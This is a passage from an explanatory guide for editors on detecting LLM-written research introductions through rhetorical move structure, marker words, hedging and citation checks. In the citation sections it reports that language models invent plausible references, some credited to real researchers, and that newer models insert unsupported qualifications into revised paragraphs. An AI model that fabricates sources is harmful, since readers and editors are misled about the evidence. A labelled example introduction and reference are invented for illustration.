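Asking for variety may not help much either, judging from opinion essays. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that human writers tended to follow one supporting paragraph with another, while LLMs moved on sooner to a proposal. It labelled 71.5% of the paragraphs in one group of human essays as argument, and the rest as explanation or narration. For LLM essays prompted to be diverse, the figure was still 89.7%. Asking for "a less formulaic introduction" may likewise leave the LLM's structure in place, though nobody seems to have tested this.

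### Drafts written from a title

All of these models had the full paper and its sources. *An Analysis of Rhetorical Structures in English Language Teaching Research Article Introduction* (Loonlawan, 2024) found that an LLM that has only the title produces a different structure. This master's thesis compares 14 introductions from English language teaching journals, all published well before ChatGPT, with 14 that GPT-4o wrote from the same titles. Two people labelled them by hand using a 13-step version of the CARS model, and they agreed almost perfectly on a trial batch of four introductions.

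| Step | Human introductions containing it | ChatGPT introductions containing it | Total uses, human | Total uses, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the topic is important | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 | 25 |
| Reviewing earlier research | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 39 | 9 |
| Indicating a gap | 8 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 10 | 91 |
| Giving positive reasons for the study | 2 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 2 | 24 |
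| Announcing the present study | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 21 | 38 |
| Presenting research questions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 6 | 0 |

ChatGPT mentioned a gap in knowledge between six and seven times per introduction, while the human authors did so less than once. It reviewed very little literature because, given only the title, it could say that knowledge was lacking but had few studies to discuss. It often stated its purpose only as addressing "these gaps", while the human authors described what they had done and to whom.

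Sadallah and colleagues gave their models the cited works, and reviewing earlier research was the most common step in every set of introductions the models wrote, as it was in the originals. A thin literature review therefore points to an author who gave the LLM little to work with, but it won't help identify text from an LLM that had the sources.

The two studies also differ on missing moves. Six of ChatGPT's 14 title-only introductions never reached Move 3, so readers learned why more research was needed but not what this study was. Only one of the 14 human introductions omitted it. Human authors who left out a move usually left out Move 2, as four of Loonlawan's 14 did. Failing to identify a research gap is therefore some evidence of a human author, while failing to introduce the study is some evidence of an LLM that knew only the title. An author who drafts an introduction this way would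 probably notice that the study is missing and add it, so the second sign may be rare in submitted papers.

Loonlawan found that ChatGPT's introductions were no less varied in structure than the human ones, with seven different move sequences against six. But all of ChatGPT's sequences began with Move 1 followed by Move 2, while three of the human writers went directly from Move 1 (territory) to Move 3 (the study). With 14 texts on each side, the number of sequences means little, but the direct jump from territory to study matches what Sadallah and colleagues found in a larger sample with newer models.

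Other researchers have mostly compared abstracts, which have their own set of moves. *A Genre-Based Comparison of Chat-GPT-Generated Abstracts Versus Human-Authored Abstracts* (El-Dakhs, Afzaal and Siyanova-Chanturia, 2026) analysed 320 abstracts in applied linguistics, half of them written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's abstracts had fewer combinations of moves, included less on background and methods, and put too much weight on findings. The reduced variety matches the results for introductions. The emphasis on findings has no clear equivalent there, because authors may leave their results out of an introduction.

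### Labelling an introduction by hand

The following introduction is invented, as are the works it cites.

> Subtitled video has become an important resource for language learners, most of whom can now watch foreign films and series at home. Ito (2015) found that students remembered more new words when they watched with subtitles, and Brandt (2019) found the same for beginners. However, both studies tested students on the day they watched. Studies of reading suggest that learners forget many new words within a week (Okafor, 2020). It is therefore unclear whether students who watched with subtitles still know more words a month later. To find out how long the benefit lasts, we tested 90 students one day and four weeks after they had watched the same film.

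A reader asks of each sentence what the author is doing at that point. Neighbouring sentences with the same function count as one segment.

| Sentence | Step | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitled video has become… | Claiming centrality (Move 1) | Presents the topic as important |
| Most learners can now… | Topic generalization (Move 1) | Makes a general statement without a source |
| Ito found… Brandt found… | Reviewing previous research (Move 1) | Both sentences report particular findings |
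| However, both studies… | Indicating a gap (Move 2) | Names something that earlier work left out |
| Studies of reading suggest… | Reviewing previous research (Move 1) | Goes back to the literature |
| It is therefore unclear… | Indicating a gap (Move 2) | Restates the gap in a sharper form |
| Do students who watched… | Question raising (Move 2) | Turns the gap into a question |
| This study aims… | Outlining purpose (Move 3) | States the aim |
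| We tested 90 students… | Announcing present research (Move 3) | Describes what the researchers did |

The introduction has nine segments, and its moves run 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. It opens by claiming importance, covers all three moves and uses seven of the ten steps, compared with an average of 5.3 in human-written introductions. Its first three segments form the sequence that GPT-5.5 produces most often, and it moves backwards only once, from the niche to the literature. All of this is typical of the LLM-drafted sets, so a reader following the findings would lean toward an LLM.

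These features should be treated as only slight evidence that a model wrote the introduction, because many human authors write this way. Almost half of them open with a claim of importance, and 72% cover all three moves. The features also aren't independent evidence. An author who follows the textbook will produce most of them together, so finding four isn't four times as convincing as finding one.

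The labels are also open to dispute. "Subtitled video has become an important resource" could be read as a general statement about the field rather than a claim of importance. The first two sentences would then merge into one segment, and the total would fall to six steps, which is still above the human average but less striking. A reader who already suspects an LLM will be tempted to settle such cases in favor of that suspicion, so it is sensible to label the whole text before counting.

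Suppose instead that the author had begun with Ito and Brandt, gone straight to the aim and then described the test. The sequence would be reviewing previous research, outlining purpose and announcing present research. Specialists would see without being told that nobody had tested students after a month. Some human authors rely on readers to notice such a gap, but the models seldom do. The edit similarity between this version and the longer one is 1 − 6/9, or 0.33, the same as the average for two unrelated human-written introductions.

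### The blind test

The student in the blind test by Sadallah and colleagues knew nothing about the project and worked only from the CARS guidelines and a short summary of the models' habits. Claude wrote all 60 LLM-drafted introductions. The student used a five-point scale, from sure that the text was human to sure that it was AI, and never chose the middle point.

The student was right on 108 of the 120 introductions. The student caught all 30 of the introductions Claude wrote from the CARS-guided prompt and 24 of the 30 it wrote from the basic prompt. The 80% rate for the basic prompt is more relevant to an editor, since few authors are likely to paste a manual on move analysis into their request. But with only 30 texts, the student's true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

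For half of the texts, coloured highlights showed GPT-5.5's move labels. The student got 54 of 60 right both with and without the highlights, and reported working out the moves mentally when there were none. A reviewer who knows the scheme therefore probably doesn't need software to apply it.

The student gave the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and the writing style for only 15. Sadallah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy came from the structure, not the writing. The result suggests this, but the student had just read a manual and a summary that were all about structure, so structure would naturally come to mind as the reason. People often can't say what prompted an impression, and smooth prose may have contributed without the student noticing. A second reader with no summary, or with a summary of stylistic signs, would have settled the question.

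Another weakness of the summary is that its tendencies came from the same 76 papers used in the test, so the student in effect had advance information about them. Readers might do somewhat worse with the summary on new papers, even in the same field. The drop could be larger in another field, because human-written introductions differ between fields. Sadallah and colleagues cite earlier research showing that two branches of applied linguistics arrange their introductions in almost unrelated ways. In a field where nearly everyone states a gap, readers could rarely use a missing gap statement as a clue.

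Claude should have been one of the harder models to spot, since its sequences were among the closest to the originals. But the test involved only one student and one model. Earlier tests showed that individual readers differ a lot, so this student might have done well without the guidelines. Still, the 90% success rate is much higher than most readers achieved on introductions without guidance.

### When one author plans and another writes

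Sadallah and colleagues chose structure partly because they expect it to survive paraphrasing, which removes most stylistic signs. They didn't test this, and all their LLM-drafted introductions were unedited. Existing tests use other kinds of text.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, counted how often clauses in news, essays, creative writing and scientific preprints stood in relations such as elaboration, contrast or attribution to a source. They compared the resulting profiles of different versions of a text on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. LLM text and a humanized version of it, edited to hide its origin, scored 0.95. Human text and an LLM-polished version scored 0.92, while human text and LLM text scored only 0.84. On average, editing changes the wording much more than it changes these relations.

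The polished human texts scored 0.92 against the human originals and 0.89 against LLM-generated text. This difference is small compared with the variation of about 0.08 between texts, so many polished texts must have been closer to the LLM's profile than to their own author's.

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested the effect of rewording directly on company blog posts, a test that introductions still lack. An LLM scored each post on 176 features of structure, such as what evidence it offers and in what order it presents its points, and a classifier used the scores to tell 2,250 posts that predate ChatGPT from AI versions of them. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 97.0 out of 100, and 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts. Madler works for a company, Sitefire, and the test covers only rewording by the same model. An author who revises an LLM's introduction by hand can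 also delete the claim of importance, cut two of the three gaps and move the aim to the top, and the test doesn't measure how much of the signal would remain after such changes.

An LLM can also write from a person's plan, in which case the structure of the text should look human. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that judges only an outline of each document, which an LLM extracts. Each item in the outline has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. The paper tests the detector on documents that LLMs wrote from human plans of increasing detail. It flagged 95% of the documents when the prompt gave only the topic, but 7% when the prompt contained the full outline of a human-written document. Pangram, a commercial detector that judges wording, still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines, since an LLM had written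 every sentence.

The same pattern held for academic abstracts. When an LLM wrote new abstracts from human-written ones, the outline detector flagged 8% of the new abstracts and Pangram flagged 96%. The outline detector also worked in the opposite case, though less well. When seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 short stories by hand from outlines of AI stories, it flagged 68% of them and Pangram flagged 8%.

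These results may not apply directly to moves. The outlines record content as well as the role of each part, and the flag rate fell most when the plans began to include content. The detector therefore seems to depend more on what a document contains than on the order of its parts, which is what a CARS analysis examines.

Still, the same reasoning should hold for an introduction. If an author writes four bullet points per paragraph and an LLM turns them into prose, the author has chosen the steps and their order, so a reader who checks the structure will probably find nothing wrong, even if the sentences sound artificial. If the LLM planned the argument and the author rewrote every sentence, the structure may be the only remaining trace of the LLM. Checking the structure is therefore a better way to find out who planned the argument than who wrote the sentences. An editor whose journal requires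 authors to disclose any use of an LLM will need to check the wording too.

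## Checking the wording

Miletić and Falk provide the best evidence on how an LLM changes the wording of an introduction, because their LLM-edited passages came mostly from introductions. They took one early paragraph from each of 3,000 computational linguistics papers from 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve it with one of ten prompts. They also compared 20,259 papers published from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 published from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

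The published papers show how the field's vocabulary changed after ChatGPT, but the topics changed too, so a word like "prompt" became common for reasons unrelated to style. In the paired passages the topic stays the same, so any difference comes from the LLM. A change that appears in both comparisons is probably due to LLM use.

The table gives uses per million words. Miletić and Falk counted all forms of a word together, so "good" includes "better" and "best".

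| Word or phrase | Published papers, 2020–2022 | Published papers, mid-2023–2024 | Passages as the authors wrote them | Same passages after GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilize | 222 | 454 | 257 | 1,906 |
| use (verb) | 5,280 | 4,675 | 4,396 | 2,934 |
| comprehensive | 52 | 176 | 104 | 379 |
| good | 744 | 587 | 543 | 241 |
| crucial | 70 | 147 | 112 | 387 |
| very | 335 | 234 | 231 | 58 |
| thus | 451 | 364 | 488 | 99 |
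| it is important to note | 7 | 22 | 10 | 72 |

More formal words replace plain ones. The shifts are much larger in the passages than in the published papers, as one would expect if an LLM had rewritten only part of the later papers. GPT-3.5 also made the passages more promotional, using "valuable" about five times as often as the authors had and "superior" almost nine times as often. Sometimes it only replaced one stock sentence with another, so "the paper is organized as follows" became rare and "the paper is structured as follows" became common.

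Some words also changed their meaning. "Utilize" meant using something to its full potential in a group of sentences that came mostly from the earlier papers, but just "use" in a group that came mostly from the later ones. Each group was split only about 60 to 40 between earlier and later papers, so a loose "utilize" is weak evidence of where any one sentence came from.

GPT-3.5 added adverbial clauses, negations and commas, and cut brackets and conjunctions. But when Miletić and Falk combined 24 such features in a model to tell later published passages from earlier ones, it did only moderately well. Given one passage from each period, the model would correctly identify the later one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

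Miletić and Falk showed 20 researchers in the field pairs of passages, one original and one improved by an LLM, without saying which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, the readers preferred the LLM's version by an average of 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The 0.08 for trustworthiness could be chance. Miletić and Falk had chosen the pairs by hand and excluded those with obvious LLM artifacts, which probably helped the LLM's version. In interviews afterwards, five of the readers were generally negative about LLM writing, although their ratings and those of the others had favoured it.

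### Longer words, varied words and even sentences

Word length, the average number of letters or syllables per word, is the simplest feature to measure. Replacing "use" with "utilize" adds four letters. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The average word had 5.36 letters in the papers of 2021 to 2023 and 5.63 in those of 2024 to 2026, a larger increase than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Longer words also raise scores on readability formulas, as in the GPT-4 trial on medical introductions.

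But words began getting longer in about 2021 or 2022, and the 2024 conference was the first whose papers could have been written with ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs sped up a drift that had already started, so long words alone don't show that an LLM drafted a paper.

Lexical diversity means how far a text draws on different words instead of repeating the same ones. The basic measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Take two sentences:

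- "We tested the roofs, and the roofs cooled the rooms."
- "We tested planted roofs, which cooled the rooms below them."

Both have ten tokens. The first uses "the" three times and "roofs" twice, so it has seven types and a ratio of 7/10, or 0.7. The second repeats nothing, so its ratio is 1. Together they have 20 tokens but only 11 types, and the ratio drops to 0.55. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because writers reuse more words. Comparing a 400-word introduction with an 800-word one would therefore make the shorter one's vocabulary look richer. Researchers avoid this by comparing passages of equal length, or by averaging the ratio over a window that slides through the text.

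The findings on vocabulary diversity conflict. Miletić and Falk found that the passages were less varied after GPT-3.5 had improved them, though not on every measure. Kosch and colleagues found the opposite trend in published papers, where their length-adjusted measure of diversity rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. They computed it on the first 1,500 words of each paper, which in recent papers covers the introduction and perhaps the start of the next section. The tools may have changed since GPT-3.5, or new topics in the field may have brought new words. Either way, a reader in 2026 can't safely use the range of an introduction's vocabulary to tell whether an LLM or a human wrote it.

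Sentence-length variation, the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the average, is the usual test of the common complaint that LLM prose has a monotonous rhythm. Three sentences of 10, 20 and 30 words score about 0.41, and three of 18, 20 and 22 words score about 0.08. Some readers Miletić and Falk interviewed said that uniform sentence length made them suspect an LLM, but the typical score in the conference papers was 0.54 both before and after 2024. If LLMs made sentence lengths much more uniform, the score should have fallen by now.

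The grammar within sentences may have become more uniform, though. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints from 2015 to April 2026. Among other things, they measured how many layers of phrases nest inside one another in a sentence. After November 2022 the deepest nesting began to decline in all four of their collections, which cover artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. Nesting also varied less between sentences of the same abstract. Nobody could check this by eye, and the researchers measured it with parsing software that they hadn't validated on their abstracts.

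### Hedges and emphatic words

Hedges such as "might", "may" and "suggest" make a claim more cautious, and boosters such as "obviously" and "demonstrate" make it more emphatic. Researchers usually count both using fixed word lists, so they count a "may" in a quoted sentence as if the author had written it.

The results depend heavily on the kind of text. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in those of British students. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 published articles with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Hedges and boosters were common in both. The clearer difference was that ChatGPT seldom used "we" or "our", which may be because it was given only a topic and had no study of its own to describe. ChatGPT also used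 more signposts such as "first" and "in conclusion", about 27 per 10,000 words against 14. But its articles averaged about 2,300 words and the published ones 7,300, and a short article with all the usual sections needs more signposts for its length.

In published abstracts, the trend in hedging differs by field. *SciZoom* (2026), which covers machine learning papers, reports that hedging fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 words per 1,000, and interprets this as LLMs stripping out caution. Hubarava and Ineichen also found that the trend turned downward in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but it turned upward in medicine. In the full papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, hedging did not change, while boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000 words. A reader of one introduction therefore can't know from these results whether to look for more hedging or less.

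Newer models also add a different kind of caution that word lists miss. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ...", which contains no "may" or "suggest". Two of the four kinds of paragraph they used, claims of novelty over earlier work and lists of contributions, are typical of introductions.

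| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, novelty paragraphs | Contribution paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

At GPT-6-astra's rates, 600 words of such paragraphs would contain two to five unsupported qualifications, compared with at most one in human-written ones. The rates were higher still in paragraphs on results and discussion, at about 1.3.

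Whether models add pointless qualifications depends on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish a paragraph, none of them added qualifications. Most of the effect appeared when the request was to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, and the effect was largest when the request was to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When GPT-6-astra wrote new paragraphs from a list of each paper's methods and results, with no mention of reviewers, its rates were 0.12 for novelty paragraphs and 0.07 for contribution paragraphs, close to the authors' own. Pointless caution in an introduction therefore suggests that an author asked a recent GPT model to make the text safe from criticism. It is much weaker evidence that a model drafted the introduction.

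An editor doesn't have the original paragraph to compare with, but does have the rest of the paper. Two PhD students who checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers judged most of the qualifications it added redundant. They also found that the claims it removed outright had mostly been overstated. If an introduction claims less than the results section demonstrates, the difference is worth asking about, whether a person or a model wrote it.

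### Phrases that keep coming back

Phrases can be more telling than single words, because two authors are less likely to arrive at the same three or four words by chance. In the machine learning abstracts of *SciZoom*, "existing methods often" appeared 10.3 times as often after ChatGPT's release as before, and "recent advancements in" 9.5 times. These ratios compare raw counts, and the later collection was 1.68 times as large, so the real increases are about sixfold. Both phrases also suit introductions, where the first usually leads into a gap in earlier research and the second is a standard way to open.

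Contrast is the newest habit to get attention. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words, and it was higher still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. If these whole-paper rates held for introductions, a 600-word introduction would have used the phrase about 0.08 times on average in 2019 and 0.6 times in 2026.

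Writers need to contrast things, and most of these uses are harmless. Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers, labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, though each would find at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. The annoying uses tended to disparage the rejected alternative, which the reviewers more often judged to be a straw man.

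Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on human or automated preferences between pairs of answers. A rater may like the precision of a single contrast without seeing how it reads when repeated. This explanation is a conjecture, but they did find that the raters behind open training datasets favour the construction.

### Why word lists age

"Delve", the most famous marker word, is already useless in at least one field. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, it and its variants appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues also tested a published list of 17 marker words. By 2024, 11 of them had at least doubled in frequency, but by 2026 only six were still at least double their old rate. Someone who applied the 2024 list to a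 2026 introduction would be looking mostly for words that LLM users no longer leave in.

One reason is that authors learn which words are associated with LLMs and can easily delete them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that "delve" began to fall in preprint abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Few authors would think to delete "significant", and readers would have no reason to find it suspicious. Hubarava and Ineichen found the same pattern, in which "delve" and "insight" rose and then fell while "across" and "align" kept rising.

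The models change as well. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o added almost no unsupported qualifications, but these became common in newer versions over the next two years. A reader who learned to spot LLM prose by GPT-3.5's "utilize" would have to learn new signs for a model that overuses "rather than".

People may also be adopting LLM vocabulary themselves. Kosch and colleagues cite a study that found marker words becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, note that some writers may copy LLM vocabulary while others avoid it, and that it is unclear which effect is stronger. They believe both are smaller than the effect of LLM editing. That may be right for a whole literature, but it doesn't help in judging one author, who may copy or avoid these words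 far more than most.

Word lists also transfer poorly between fields. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), "delve" was more common in the arts, social sciences and business, while "underscore" dominated in science and engineering. The list that Kosch and colleagues tested includes "tapestry", which barely occurs in their conference's papers except in 1995, when it was the name of a piece of software.

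### What one marker word shows

At the rates that Miletić and Falk found, and if uses are scattered at random, the word "crucial" would appear at least once in about 7% of 600-word human-written introductions and in about 21% of those that GPT-3.5 had improved. Finding it is therefore some evidence of LLM editing. But about four in five of the LLM-edited introductions would not contain it, so its absence is almost no evidence of human writing.

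Published papers also contain many marker words that would probably have been there without LLMs. "Crucial" appeared 70 times per million words before ChatGPT and 147 times after, so nearly half of the later uses would have been expected anyway. That share is larger for very common markers. Holzwarth and colleagues found "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 and estimate that 33% would have contained it without LLMs, so about two-thirds of the abstracts with the word would probably have had it anyway.

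Rare words are better evidence when they turn up. The verb "underscore" rose about twentyfold in the computational linguistics papers, from 2.5 to 53.5 uses per million words. But even at the later rate, only about 3% of 600-word introductions would contain it. Authors also learn to remove conspicuous words like this, as they did with "delve".

Marker words are more likely to cast suspicion on some human writers than on others. Holzwarth and colleagues found that, before 2023, papers from countries where most people speak English natively used these words much more than papers from elsewhere, probably because many of them, such as "invaluable", are uncommon. By 2025 the two groups used them at nearly the same rate. A fluent writer who has always liked such words now looks like an LLM user. Someone who learned English later and used an LLM only to fix the language may also be suspected of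 having the whole text written. Hubarava and Ineichen warn against using their findings to screen individual papers, partly because suspicion would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers.

Several markers in one introduction are better evidence than one, and programs that combine many features of style rely on this. But the markers aren't independent, because someone who writes "utilize" probably also writes "comprehensive", with or without a model's help.

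Marker words also can't show whether an LLM drafted an introduction or only edited it. When GPT-3.5 edited 3,000 human-written passages, it filled them with "utilize" and "crucial".

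## Checking the citations and the claims

A reader who judges structure or wording can only say that a text resembles LLM writing. Citations and factual claims are easier to test, because an editor can compare them with a library database or the rest of the paper. The easiest check is whether each cited work exists. The editor can then check whether the work supports the sentence that cites it, whether the claimed gap in the literature is real, and whether the paper does the work described in its introduction.

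### Does each reference exist?

An LLM with no source to copy from writes a reference as it writes any other text, by choosing words that are likely to come next, so it can cite a work that does not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Invented references made up 55% of the answers across all 26 models and 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21% of the references it did supply were invented.

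Most authors now have web search, but models that use it still make many citation errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full entry. The models got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones, which suggests that the models still rely on memory even when they can search.

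In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten search-enabled systems had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the addresses in the final answers were dead. An author whose LLM has such a tool can therefore avoid most invented citations, so this sign of LLM use may become rarer.

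Invented references have become more common in published papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and had reached one in 277 by early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of *SIGCSE TS*, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language processing conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

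Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got a much larger number. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some titles fail to match because of formatting errors or because no database lists the work, so they took the failure rate before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. They estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections in 2025.

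These counts are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 8,100 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found there in just over three years. The audit could only catch invented references that carried an identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that the audit's researchers never estimated how many they missed. For the larger estimate, Zhao and colleagues assumed that nothing except LLMs raised the failure rate after 2022. The true number probably lies between the two, but both methods show a steep rise.

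Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references. In the *Lancet* audit 91% did, and Zhao and colleagues also found invented references spread thinly over many papers. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of 50 surveys of AI research, four papers contained all 13 invented references, and one of them contained seven. Checking a sample is a poor strategy when so few references are invented, because an editor who looks up five references out of 40 will miss a single invented one seven times in eight.

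Software can look up the whole list, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand, of which 33 had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 of the bad ones. The false alarms usually came from errors in extracting text from the PDF or from works missing from the databases. If one reference in a list of 40 were invented, a tool like RefChecker would leave the editor about 20 to look up by hand instead of all 40.

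### Tracing one suspicious reference

The introduction on subtitled video cited Okafor (2020) for the claim that learners forget many new words within a week. Suppose its reference list contains this entry, which is also made up for the example:

> Okafor, N., Lindqvist, P., & Marsh, T. (2020). How quickly do readers forget new words? *Language Study Quarterly*, 12(3), 201–219.

The entry ends with a DOI, a permanent identifier that should open the publisher's page for the article.

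The title is the best place to start, because Rao and Callison-Burch report from earlier studies that LLMs get it right more often than any other part of a citation, and the DOI least often. A search for the exact title finds nothing in Google Scholar or in Crossref, a registry of publishers' records. A looser search finds a 2018 article on forgetting by Okafor and Reyes, under a different title in a different journal. Okafor's own publication list includes nothing with Lindqvist or Marsh. The cited journal published volume 12 in 2016, so the citation's year and volume don't match. The DOI opens an article on soil chemistry.

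No two fields in the entry lead to the same article, so it is almost certainly invented. Okafor's name made it look plausible. The invented references in the urinary surgery paper also named real urologists, and Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit authors who publish a lot.

A typing error looks different, since one field is wrong and all the others lead to the same article. An intermediate case is an entry that an LLM wrote for a real article.

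| Field | Typing error | LLM's entry for a real article | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Finds the article, perhaps after a spelling correction | Finds the article | Finds nothing |
| Authors | Correct, or one name misspelt | First author correct, co-authors often wrong | Real specialists who never wrote it, or unknown names |
| Year | Off by one, or digits swapped | Usually correct | May not fit the journal's volume |
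| Identifier | Opens the article, or fails because of one character | Opens the article or an unrelated one | Opens an unrelated article or nothing |

The middle column is based on the errors that Topaz and colleagues recorded. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal and the year were right at least 95% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the model typically kept the first author and made up the rest. A person copying a reference may drop an author or misspell a name, but has little reason to invent co-authors.

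An entry of this middle kind doesn't show that the author never read the paper. Rao and Callison-Burch's models garbled entries for papers the prompt named correctly, so an author who knows a paper well could get a wrong entry by asking an LLM to format it.

Some real works are also hard to find, especially theses, older book chapters and articles in languages that databases cover badly. Before treating a reference as invented, an editor can ask the manuscript's author for a copy. Someone who has read the work should be able to send it or say where they found it.

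### What invented and correct references show

An invented reference is strong evidence of unchecked LLM use. LLMs often make up complete, correctly formatted references to plausible articles, which people rarely do. Even a brief search would have shown that the work doesn't exist.

In the *Lancet* figures, the share of papers with invented references was about ten times as high in early 2026 as in 2023, so something new accounts for about nine in ten of the affected 2026 papers. The share due to LLMs would be larger still if some LLM-written references had already reached print by 2023, as they probably had. However, the audit also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as possible sources, though paper mills can use LLMs too. Changes in which journals the archive covers may also have added to the rise. Zhao and colleagues provide a more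 direct link to LLMs, since papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing also had more unmatched references.

None of this proves where a particular reference came from, as Badalova and Mayr point out about both counts. It also doesn't show who wrote the sentences. An author may have written the whole introduction and asked an LLM only to find a source for one claim. An invented reference is stronger evidence that an LLM wrote the sentence when the sentence reports a specific finding of the missing work, such as a sample size or a percentage, because whoever made up the reference probably made up the finding too.

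An editor can infer almost nothing about who wrote a text from correct references. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of LLM help, while the *Lancet* audit found an invented reference in only one paper in 277 a few weeks later. Even if the audit missed nine in ten affected papers, the great majority of papers with LLM help would contain no invented references. If authors check the list or give the LLM the papers they want it to cite, every reference may be real even though the LLM wrote every sentence.

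### How much depends on what the author supplies

Garg and colleagues measured the effect of supplying the sources. They varied the input to one of their five models, LLaMA 4 Maverick, on the 800 NAACL papers and counted how many of the works it cited were also in the authors' own list.

| What the model received | Share of its citations in the authors' list, detailed prompt | Same, medium-length prompt | Share of the authors' list it cited, detailed prompt |
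|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 24% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Title and abstract | 36% | 2% | 12% |
| Title, abstract and related papers | 94% | 85% | 56% |

With the related papers supplied, the other four models scored 87–91%. This jump is unsurprising because the prompt included the authors' own list, but about 6% of the citations still came from outside it. With only the title supplied, the detailed prompt, which prescribed four paragraphs and their contents, produced far more matches than the medium one.

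The first row doesn't show that 76% of the citations were invented, because a real and relevant paper counts as a miss if the original paper didn't cite it. A listed paper counts as a hit even if the model attached it to the wrong claim. Garg and colleagues say they don't treat the original citations as the only right answer.

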